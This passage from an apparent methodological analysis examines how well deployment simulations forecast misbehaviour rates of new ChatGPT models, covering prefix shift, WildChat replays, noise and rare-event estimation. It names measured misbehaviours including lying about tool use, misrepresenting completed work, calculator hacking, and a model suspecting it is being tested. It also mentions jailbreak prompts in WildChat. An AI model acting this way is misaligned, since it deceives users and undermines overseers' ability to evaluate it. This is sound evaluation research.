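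A forecast based on such histories would overestimate the attack rate of a new model that continues attacks but rarely starts them, if its predecessor started them more often. This is because the old sessions would contain more attacks in progress than the new model's own sessions will.

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. Deployment simulation for agents has the same limit, because if a model can tell that its tool results are invented, testers cannot assume it would treat real files and people the same way.

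## How the age and source of the conversations matter

The conversations behind the GPT-5.4 forecast were on average about ten weeks older than the traffic it predicted. A developer can narrow this gap by using only its latest logs. Outside researchers face a much larger gap, because the public conversations available to them can be years old and come from far weaker models.

### Changes from week to week

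Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates varied within each deployment with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. They left out GPT-5.4, which had only two weeks of data, and any week with less than half the median number of conversations.

For the median behaviour, rates varied more within a deployment than between consecutive deployments. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between deployments, so the largest changes came with a new model. The published rates fit this pattern. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate for hate rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 turns, while self-harm barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.5.

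Within one deployment, the same model writes both the earlier turns and the final reply, so the weekly variation can't come from a change of author. If it comes from changes in what people ask, then for a typical behaviour the date of the conversations may matter as much as which of two successive models took part in them.

However, OpenAI also changes its products during a deployment. If it added a system-prompt instruction in October to admit when the model hadn't searched, the rate of false claims would fall even though users were asking the same things. OpenAI can also change a model without renaming it. In its August update, it reported that the original GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe replies to difficult prompts about gore 60.4 per cent of the time, the May version 79.7 per cent and the June version 82.7 per cent. The weekly data covers different models, but similar updates to those models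 would look like changes in traffic. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that system-prompt updates and other adjustments confound their comparison.

Chance also affects weekly results more, because a week contains far fewer conversations than a whole deployment. The figures in the table come from applying the earlier noise formula to a behaviour that occurs in 20 of every 100,000 turns, assuming that OpenAI's samples were spread evenly over time. The last column gives the ratio between two weeks' measured rates that would be exceeded half the time by chance alone, if the true rate were the same in both weeks.

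| Deployment | Length of sample | Conversations per week | Bad replies per week | Typical ratio from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14 weeks | 14,400 | 3 | 1.8× |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 weeks | 50,000 | 10 | 1.4× |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 weeks | 26,900 | 5 | 1.5× |

For comparison, the median change in disallowed content over the two releases was about 1.6×. Noise could therefore account for much of the weekly variation in rare behaviours. Noise matters less for common behaviours. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in about 268 of every 100,000 turns, or about 72 times in each week's sample, so chance would typically produce a ratio of only 1.1×.

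### Choosing a sampling window

Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long period because this covers more kinds of conversation and makes the forecast less dependent on the season. After seeing the weekly data, they concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better.

Whether recent data is better depends on how closely neighbouring weeks resemble each other. In both of the invented examples below, the weekly rate varies by a factor of two, but recent data is better in only one of them.

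| Pattern | Rate per 100,000 in six successive weeks | Rate in the next week | Forecast from all six weeks | Forecast from the last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 22 | 15 (1.5× too low) | 20 (1.1× too low) |
| Fluctuation | 10, 20, 10, 20, 10, 20 | 10 | 15 (1.5× too high) | 20 (2× too high) |

The finding that rates vary widely from week to week is a weak argument for a short window unless the rates also drift in one direction or stay high or low for several weeks at a time. A measure of how much the rates vary can't show whether they do either.

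Before release, a developer could test whether the age of the conversations matters by having the candidate answer the same number of prefixes from each week of the old logs, with one system prompt, one version of the software and one set of graders. Changes to the old model or its instructions would then affect the earlier assistant turns but not the replies being graded. If the candidate's rate for a behaviour rises or falls steadily across the weeks, the developer should use the latest weeks. If the rate varies without a trend, a longer window is safer, and the spread between weeks gives a margin of error for the forecast.

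ChatGPT is busy enough to supply 200,000 conversations in a week, so the number of conversations probably doesn't limit OpenAI's choice. The main weakness of using a single week is that it may be unusual, for example because of an election or a school holiday.

When releases are frequent, even a long window covers little of the year. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July. A developer preparing for April's tax questions would have to go back to the previous April, when people were talking to a much older model. The developer could take only the opening messages from that period, which contain no assistant text, and use recent logs for longer conversations.

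### Forecasts from WildChat

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of about a million conversations. The researchers offered free access to two chatbots, one based on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, to people who agreed to share their transcripts. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and about 76 per cent are with GPT-3.5.

Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They graded the replies in the usual way and compared the rates with those in each model's real ChatGPT traffic.

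Forecasts from WildChat conversations had an average factor error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent production conversations. These averages appear to be geometric means, since the 20 published errors for GPT-5.4 have a geometric mean of 1.75× but an ordinary mean of 2.6×. The ordinary mean is higher because it gives more weight to the 20.7× error on calculator hacking. A typical WildChat forecast therefore had about 1.4 times the factor error of a typical forecast from recent production conversations. Part of that difference may be noise, since the WildChat sample was half the size of most of the production samples.

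Most categories had an average error below 3×. This is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, but a developer could do better by using an earlier model's real rates as the forecast. According to the published figures, forecasting GPT-5.4's rates this way from GPT-5.2's gives an average error of about 1.8×. Outside researchers usually don't have the real rates, so a forecast within a factor of three is still useful to them.

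Tests on WildChat conversations also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This makes them only somewhat useful for comparing models.

Sheahan and Carroll ran a larger version of the test with two more models, o3 and GPT-5. For each behaviour, they ranked the five models by their rates on WildChat and by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its real one, even though the behaviour was new with that model.

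Some figures in the two publications differ because of the extra models. For instance, both publications include a test in which the grader can't see the model's private reasoning, which outside researchers usually can't see either. In this test, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1× in the paper, which was not a statistically significant increase, and from 3.6× to 4.0× in the companion post. In the post, the error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

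### Where the public conversations fall short

Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours they associate with agentic use than for the other categories. The six are misrepresenting completed work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty.

That figure can't describe the typical error. These six are most of the post's eight misalignment categories, which had an average error of 3.6×. If the six had errors averaging 37 times those of the other two, the average for all eight would be at least 15×. The 37-fold difference probably comes from an ordinary mean dominated by a few very large errors. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse in a separate test that allows for noise in rare events, so they really are less accurate, though it's unclear by how much.

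WildChat's users were talking to chatbots that didn't browse the web or work through long tasks, so they had little reason to ask for either. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, Zhao and colleagues classed 61.9 per cent of opening requests as creative writing or general assistance and 6.7 per cent as coding. Three per cent of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample consisted only of a greeting, which gives a model no opportunity to lie about a search.

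In other respects, WildChat conversations may draw more misbehaviour from a model than ordinary traffic does. WildChat's users didn't need an account, and an automated filter flagged 6 per cent of their messages as toxic, most of them for sexual content. Many users had copied prompts from the internet designed to get round the chatbot's restrictions. One such prompt appears 3,903 times. Forecasts from WildChat can therefore be too high for some behaviours and too low for others.

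The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much less common than in Codex. WildChat would probably give even worse forecasts for coding agents, but OpenAI has not tested this.

A larger version of WildChat includes more recent public data, up to July 2025. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations and users in the later months. The spikes seemed to be mostly non-conversational activity, so the study used only data from before September 2024.

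### What WildChat shows about authorship

The assistant turns in WildChat come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than the models in these tests and make different mistakes and have different habits from GPT-5.4. If earlier assistant turns strongly affected most misbehaviour, forecasts from WildChat might have been far worse.

But most of the sample contained very little assistant text. About 67 per cent of the conversations had two user turns or fewer, which leaves at most one earlier reply in the prefix. Zhao and colleagues report that about 59 per cent of conversations in the full dataset had only one exchange, so discarding the reply leaves no text from the old model.

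Suppose that the old model's turns doubled the rate of some behaviour in conversations with three or more user turns, which make up a third of the total, and had no effect in the rest. If the rate were otherwise the same in all conversations, the forecast would rise by only a third. An effect of that size would be hard to notice when forecasts are off by 2.44× on average, particularly since differences in users and topics could offset it.

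OpenAI's sampling also kept the WildChat prefixes short. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT data by message, which favours long conversations, but sampled WildChat by whole conversation. Sampling WildChat by message would reduce the share of prefixes with no assistant text from about 59 to 39 per cent, making the test more informative about authorship and more like the one on production data.

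Earlier replies matter in longer WildChat conversations. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 copied errors from GPT-4's turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) removed the assistant's earlier turns from technical WildChat conversations with five to ten exchanges. This did the most harm when the user continued without commenting on the last reply, for instance by adding information. The result relies on GPT-5 mini's judgement, which some other models tried as judges did not support.

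WildChat might work better for OpenAI's models because older OpenAI models wrote its replies. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare their ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

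This suggests that the source of the conversations has little effect on a broad ranking of models. It is weaker evidence about rates, since every model could misbehave twice as often on WildChat as in real use without changing the order. Only the other companies can check the rates, because they hold the logs, and Williams and colleagues encourage them to do so.

### How to separate the causes

WildChat differs from current traffic in its users, topics, languages, tools and dates, and in which model wrote the assistant's turns. To isolate the effect of that last difference, a researcher has to change the assistant's turns and keep everything else the same.

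*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, tests each model with three kinds of history: one the model wrote itself, a fixed one in which GPT-5.5 wrote both sides, and the same fixed user messages with no assistant text. In some tasks, the user mentions a cat or a shellfish allergy in passing and much later asks for a recommendation. Models benefited from GPT-5.5's history, but not when the assistant's turns were missing. Good assistant turns had restated the passing remark as a requirement, which made it easier to find later. A new model that continues a conversation begun by GPT-3.5 may therefore overlook an allergy that it would have noted in its own conversation.

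For deployment simulation, the candidate would write the final reply in each of the following comparisons, with the same software, system prompt and graders.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| WildChat conversations with their original assistant turns, and the same conversations with those turns rewritten by the candidate | Authorship |
| One-message prefixes from WildChat and from recent production traffic | Users, topics, languages and dates |
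| The same two sources, using only requests that need no tools | How much of the previous difference comes from tool use |

The first comparison is flawed because the users were responding to the original replies. Someone who wrote "that code gives an error" was complaining about GPT-3.5's code, and the complaint makes no sense if the candidate's version works. The researcher could exclude such conversations, but authorship probably matters most in them, so the remaining difference would be an underestimate.

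Researchers could use a change in the old chatbot to separate the effect of its replies from that of the users and topics. In WildChat, chatbot turns were toxic more often than user turns in April and May 2023. The rate for chatbot turns then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. Researchers could have a current model continue multi-turn conversations from just before and just after that date. The two sets should have similar users and topics but different assistant turns, and each follow-up message would respond to the reply the user actually received.

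Users may also have changed their requests once the chatbot became stricter, so the researcher would need to compare the opening messages from the two periods as well. WildChat averages about 33,000 multi-turn conversations a month. By the noise formula, that is enough to detect a 1.5× difference in a behaviour that occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies, but not in most of the rarer behaviours OpenAI tracks.

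## When the shift changes a forecast

An inaccurate forecast does no harm if an accurate one would have led to the same decision. Before a release, a developer usually wants to know whether a misbehaviour will be more or less common than with the old model, and whether its rate will stay below some limit. Prefix shift matters if it could change either answer.

Suppose prefix shift could make a forecast wrong by up to a factor of s in either direction. If the simulation predicts that a rate will change by a factor of R, the real change lies between R/s and R × s. Its direction is certain only if R is greater than s or less than 1/s. Similarly, if the forecast rate is F, the developer knows whether the real rate will exceed a limit only if that limit lies outside the range from F/s to F × s.

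The table sets s at 2.5, the largest prefix shift that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4.

| Predicted rise | Possible real change | Is a rise certain? | Chance of a rise with typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.56× to 3.5× | No | 71% |
| 2× | 0.8× to 5× | No | 88% |
| 3× | 1.2× to 7.5× | Yes | 97% |
| 4× | 1.6× to 10× | Yes | 99% |

The last column uses a typical case instead of the worst one. OpenAI's forecasts had a median factor error of 1.5×, which includes environment error and chance as well as prefix shift. The percentages assume that the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The percentages for the larger rises are probably too optimistic, because a bell curve that narrow would almost never produce an error as large as the 20.7× miss on calculator hacking.

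The 1.4× row matches OpenAI's forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise to about 70 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol. A margin of 2.5× either way gives a range of 28 to 175, and the lower end is well below GPT-5.5's simulated rate of about 50. The shift would matter if OpenAI's limit for releasing the model were 100, but not if it were 200. The other three significant changes OpenAI predicted were falls of 10 to 40 per cent, and a shift of 2.5× could reverse any of them.

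A margin of 2.5× is too wide for most behaviours, because it was the largest of 20 shifts. It may be too narrow for some, since the published rates for GPT-5.2 suggest a shift of about 4× for violent wrongdoing. For a severe misbehaviour, the developer may care only about the upper end of the range. The forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, so a 2.5× underestimate would mean a real rate of only about 22 per 100,000.

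### How accurate the forecasts have been

Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with real rates, for 20 behaviours at each of three releases. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others at every release. A forecaster who knows only that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare will score well. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, while using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

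The direction of change is a harder test. For disallowed content, the simulations predicted it correctly in 20 of 27 cases. They were right for 12 of the 13 large changes (1.5× or more) but only 8 of the 14 smaller ones, which is about as good as chance. Across all the behaviours OpenAI tracks, including the misalignment categories, they were right for 84 per cent of large changes.

The one miss among the 13 was sexual content at GPT-5.2's release. The simulations predicted that the rate would fall by about a third, but the real rate rose by two-thirds.

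### Whether the simulation beats assuming no change

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Before seeing GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than this assumption. They also registered a comparison with forecasts based on the Challenging Prompts. They made those forecasts by fitting a line relating each earlier model's test results to its real rates.

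The revised forecasts were frozen after release, without knowledge of the outcomes, and did not change again. Later corrections did change what the tests compared them with. A copying error had put the registered rate of GPT-5.2's fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. A programming error had also weakened the forecasts from the Challenging Prompts.

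| Version of the analysis | Wins against no change | p-value | Wins against Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the alternative. The final analysis does not support the claim that the simulation beats assuming no change. It gives some support for the claim that the simulation beats the Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

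The registered test scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of bad replies. A twofold error on a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 turns therefore counts about 60 times as much as the same error on one that occurs 5 times. Because of this weighting, three behaviours largely decided the comparison between the simulation and the forecast of no change. The simulation scored much better on lying about tools, but its loss on fabricated facts was slightly larger than that gain, and it also scored worse on calculator hacking.

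Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same. The forecast for calculator hacking missed mainly because of the test environment, so the failed hypothesis provides little evidence about prefix shift. Fabricated facts is a more worrying case, because prefix shift could explain all of its 2.5× error.

Williams and colleagues also split the results by how much the real rate changed. The simulation had a lower factor error than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5×, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. The split partly builds in this result, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by exactly as much as the rate changed.

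Before release, a developer can sort behaviours only by their predicted change. In the published figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. The simulation was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than the no-change forecast was for four of them (lying about tools, violent wrongdoing, needless requests for confirmation and awareness of being tested). It was further away for the other four (harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking and claims of real-world experience). Eight cases are too few to establish much, but they are a reason to check a predicted change against other evidence before acting on it.

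### Long conversations

The prefix shift should be larger for longer histories, but Williams and colleagues do not break down their errors by conversation length, so their results do not test this.

The table shows how long a history would have to be for the shift to matter. It extends the earlier estimate of how many GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 histories would contain a lie about tools. It uses two invented figures: GPT-5.4 lies in 200 of every 100,000 replies after an honest history, and ten times as often after a history that contains a lie.

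| Earlier assistant turns | GPT-5.2 histories with a lie | GPT-5.4 histories with a lie | Forecast per 100,000 | True rate per 100,000 | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 212 | 237 | 1.1× |
| 30 | 1.9% | 6.0% | 235 | 308 | 1.3× |
| 100 | 6.3% | 18.7% | 313 | 537 | 1.7× |
| 300 | 17.7% | 46.3% | 519 | 1,033 | 2.0× |

Even a tenfold effect barely changes the forecast for a chat with ten assistant turns. It matters in conversations with a hundred turns or more, which are unusual in chat but closer to the length of an agent's session. The calculation doesn't account for one lie making further lies more likely while the history was still being written, so the real errors could be larger. It also assumes that an old lie has as much influence as a recent one, which is consistent with the experiments by Li and colleagues.

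### Behaviour that builds up over many turns

Some misbehaviour depends on a relationship that develops during the conversation. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as replies that encourage a user to depend on the model in a harmful way or to treat it as an exclusive companion. GPT-5.2 did this in 12.6 of every 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast a rate of 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 32.1.

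Prefix shift is a plausible explanation. If GPT-5.4 is slightly warmer in each reply, its users may confide in it more, and by the twentieth message the conversation is one that GPT-5.2 would seldom have produced. A test that inserts GPT-5.4 for only one reply would miss this. Suppose that GPT-5.4 encourages reliance in 1,000 more of every 100,000 replies in intimate conversations than in others. By the covariance formula, intimate conversations would then have to make up about two percentage points more of GPT-5.4's traffic than of GPT-5.2's to account for the missing 21.5 per 100,000.

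Nobody has established that this is what happened. Prefix shift of at most 2.5× is too small to explain the whole error, but a fault in the test environment could. The forecast for harassment was also too low, by 1.7×, even though a model can insult someone in its first reply, before there is any history to borrow. Errors in both categories look more like a general fault in the test than an effect of prefix shift.

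OpenAI could measure prefix shift separately for short and long histories. If the gap widens with length for emotional reliance but not for harassment, gradual build-up is the likely cause.

Even the real rate may leave out some of the effect, because OpenAI measured it within three weeks of GPT-5.4's release, too soon to detect a dependence that takes months to form.

### How people change their requests after an upgrade

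OpenAI worries about prefix shift "especially if users adapt to new model affordances", meaning what a new model lets them do. On this point, the experiment closest to deployment simulation is *Learning to Prompt* (Lin, 2025), which studied the change from version 3 to version 4 of Midjourney, which draws pictures from written descriptions. Users of the new version wrote more about colours and photographic settings, such as "neon color" and "shutter speed". They used words like "detailed" and "realistic" less, because the new version produced detailed, realistic pictures without them.

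Lin submitted the old prompts to the new version and the new prompts to the old one, then measured how far each set of pictures moved from the typical old output towards the typical new output. The change in prompts accounted for 73 per cent of the movement, the change in software for 20 per cent, and the combination of the two for 7 per cent. Replaying old prompts on the new version would therefore have captured only a fifth of the change that users saw.

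The same proportions probably don't apply to chatbot misbehaviour. Lin measured the pictures' content, which closely follows the user's request. A chatbot's tendency to invent search results may depend much less on the user's wording.

Chatbot users also seem to change how they write when they switch models. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They removed the task from each opening message and compared the remaining wording, such as "could you please write". A user's wording was very similar across their last few sessions with GPT-3.5, but their first sessions with GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a new user's early sessions differ from each other. The difference was far too large to be chance. The study covers only opening messages, and it can't show that the new model caused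 the change.

For most forecasts, a change in wording matters less than a change in task. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports on developers at 500 companies that use Cursor, an AI coding tool. Messages per user rose by 44 per cent between July 2025 and March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among the models released. Highly complex messages increased by 68 per cent and simple ones by 22 per cent.

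These figures show roughly how wrong a forecast could be. If a misbehaviour occurs only in one kind of request, its overall rate rises by the same factor as that kind's share of traffic. If the growth figures cover the same users, the share of highly complex messages rose by a factor of 1.68/1.44, or about 1.17. A shift of that size would seldom change a decision on its own.

The timing is more troubling because OpenAI's measurement of GPT-5.4 ended three weeks after release. Developers at first used the better models for more work of the same difficulty and moved on to harder tasks only after four to six weeks. If ChatGPT users adapt at a similar pace, the published errors would leave out most of the effect, and the forecasts could become less accurate in the second month.

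Changes have been much larger among people who use coding agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly tenfold rise, during the first half of 2026, in the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A misbehaviour that arises mainly in very long tasks could have become several times more common with no change in the model's tendencies.

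Johnston and colleagues do not attribute this rise to any one model. Over the same period, the number of active users grew more than fivefold, fastest among people who weren't software developers, and OpenAI launched new versions of the app. The figure also counts users rather than requests, so the share of requests that were this long may have risen by much less.

New users may matter more than existing users who change their habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that individuals changed very little over six months. The whole population changed about three times as much, because later users differed from earlier ones. Requests to write text, for example, grew from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent of the total. An increase of that size would nearly double the rate of a misbehaviour confined to such requests, but that growth took longer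 than the ten weeks or so between OpenAI's old conversations and the traffic it was forecasting.

A model's ability also affects who chooses it. According to The Decoder, *Learning curves*, Anthropic's 2026 report on a week of Claude use in February, shows that paying users chose Opus, the most capable model, for 55 per cent of coding tasks and 45 per cent of educational ones. The ratio of coding to education was therefore about 1.5 times as high in Opus's traffic as in that of the other models. A developer that tests a new top model on conversations from a cheaper one should expect the new model's traffic to differ from those conversations in a similar way from the first day.

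People may describe the same tasks differently over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more explicit formatting instructions. Models that had learned to follow instructions from earlier prompts did not necessarily do as well on later ones.

### Larger gaps between models

All of OpenAI's published tests of ChatGPT forecasts involve closely related models. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are reasoning models released in ChatGPT within seven months. They probably share many habits of phrasing, so one model's conversation histories resemble the next one's. For 9 of the 20 behaviours, the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

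The tests are only a mild test of the method, because the prefixes are unlikely to change much between successive models in one series. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against relying on their results after "step-changes in model affordances".

Suppose a chatbot's new model can operate a user's bank account. The old logs contain no requests to move money, because the old model couldn't do it. Suppose also that the new model misbehaves in 50 of every 100,000 ordinary replies and 2,000 of every 100,000 replies to requests about the account.

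| Share of traffic that uses the new ability | Forecast per 100,000 | True rate per 100,000 | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 52 | 1.04× |
| 1% | 50 | 69.5 | 1.4× |
| 10% | 50 | 245 | 4.9× |

The error depends on how quickly people start using the new ability, so a forecast could be accurate in the week after release and wrong by a factor of five a few months later. To correct for this, the developer would have to write test requests for the new ability or collect them from early users, and estimate how common such requests will become.

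The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could have been a harder test, but OpenAI's system card for Astra contains no forecast for ChatGPT. The nearest substitute is the WildChat experiment, which used histories from much weaker models but can't isolate their effect.

### Rare behaviours

If a failure occurs at OpenAI's limit of about one in 200,000 messages, a simulation of 200,000 replies has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. A service that handles a billion messages a day would still produce about 5,000 failures a day at the first rate. It would produce about 100 a day at the second, if that rate applied to each message rather than each conversation.

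For behaviours this rare, a developer can't tell whether prefix shift is material, because any difference between runs could be due to chance. By the earlier noise formula, a tester needs six or seven bad replies in each run to detect a 2.5× shift. If the behaviour occurs once in 200,000 replies, that takes about 1.3 million replies per run.

Testers can estimate how often a model gives bad replies from fewer samples if they make those replies more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. They have it answer the same question many times, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This gave about the same estimates as repeatedly asking the original model, with 10 to 20 times fewer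 samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

These weights apply to the new reply, while the weights that correct for prefix shift apply to the history. The reply weights stay manageable because the researchers can choose an unsafe version that remains close to the original. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions, with models that don't reason before answering. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most outsiders don't.

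One experiment suggests that rare behaviours may be especially sensitive to changes in the prefixes. Researchers had a separate model reword harmful questions in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million, but it rose to about one in five with the most dangerous rewording. If a new model's users phrase such requests even slightly differently, the old conversations could give a badly wrong estimate. The effect on an overall rate would be smaller where safer and more dangerous phrasings balance out.

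In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the worst case in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measure how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, fit a curve to the ten most dangerous questions, and extend the curve to predict how dangerous the worst question will be among many more. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

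This method assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a trial release can partly correct for a difference between the two, but not for changes over time. A developer could apply either method to old conversations to better estimate how the new model behaves in them, but neither would show how often the new model's users will create more dangerous conversations.

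Williams and colleagues propose sampling the riskier old conversations and then correcting for that choice. They warn that this would still miss dangers from new abilities that the old requests do not bring out.
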